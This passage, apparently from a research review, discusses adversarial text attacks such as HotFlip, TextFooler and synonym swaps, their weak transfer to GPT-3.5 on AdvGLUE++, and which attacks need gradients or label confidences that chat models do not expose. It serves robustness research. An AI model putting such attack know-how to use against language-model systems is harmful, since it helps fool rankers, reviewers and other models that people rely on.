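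Texts made to fool one model often failed on another. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on AdvGLUE++, a collection of character and word attacks on other language models, and found that only 6.6% of the texts fooled it. This figure doesn't measure how GPT-3.5 would have done against an automatic search for texts that fool GPT-3.5 itself.

Researchers now use some old methods against new targets. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* describes using HotFlip to write passages that search systems rank highly, and using synonym swaps to attack ranking models. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tests character, word and sentence edits on language models that review scientific papers.

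Apparently no one has published a test of HotFlip, TextFooler, the genetic attack or SCPN in their original form against a leading model from 2025 or 2026. HotFlip can't attack a model whose developer keeps its gradients private, and TextFooler and the genetic attack need the model's confidence in each label, which an ordinary chat reply doesn't provide. Xu and colleagues argued that running existing attacks directly on large models would take too much computation. Their argument is convincing for the genetic attack but less so for TextFooler, which needs far fewer queries.

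Zhu et al. and Kostić et al. tested recent models on typos and synonyms, but they didn't search for the most damaging edits, so their results don't show how often an early automatic attack would succeed against these models.
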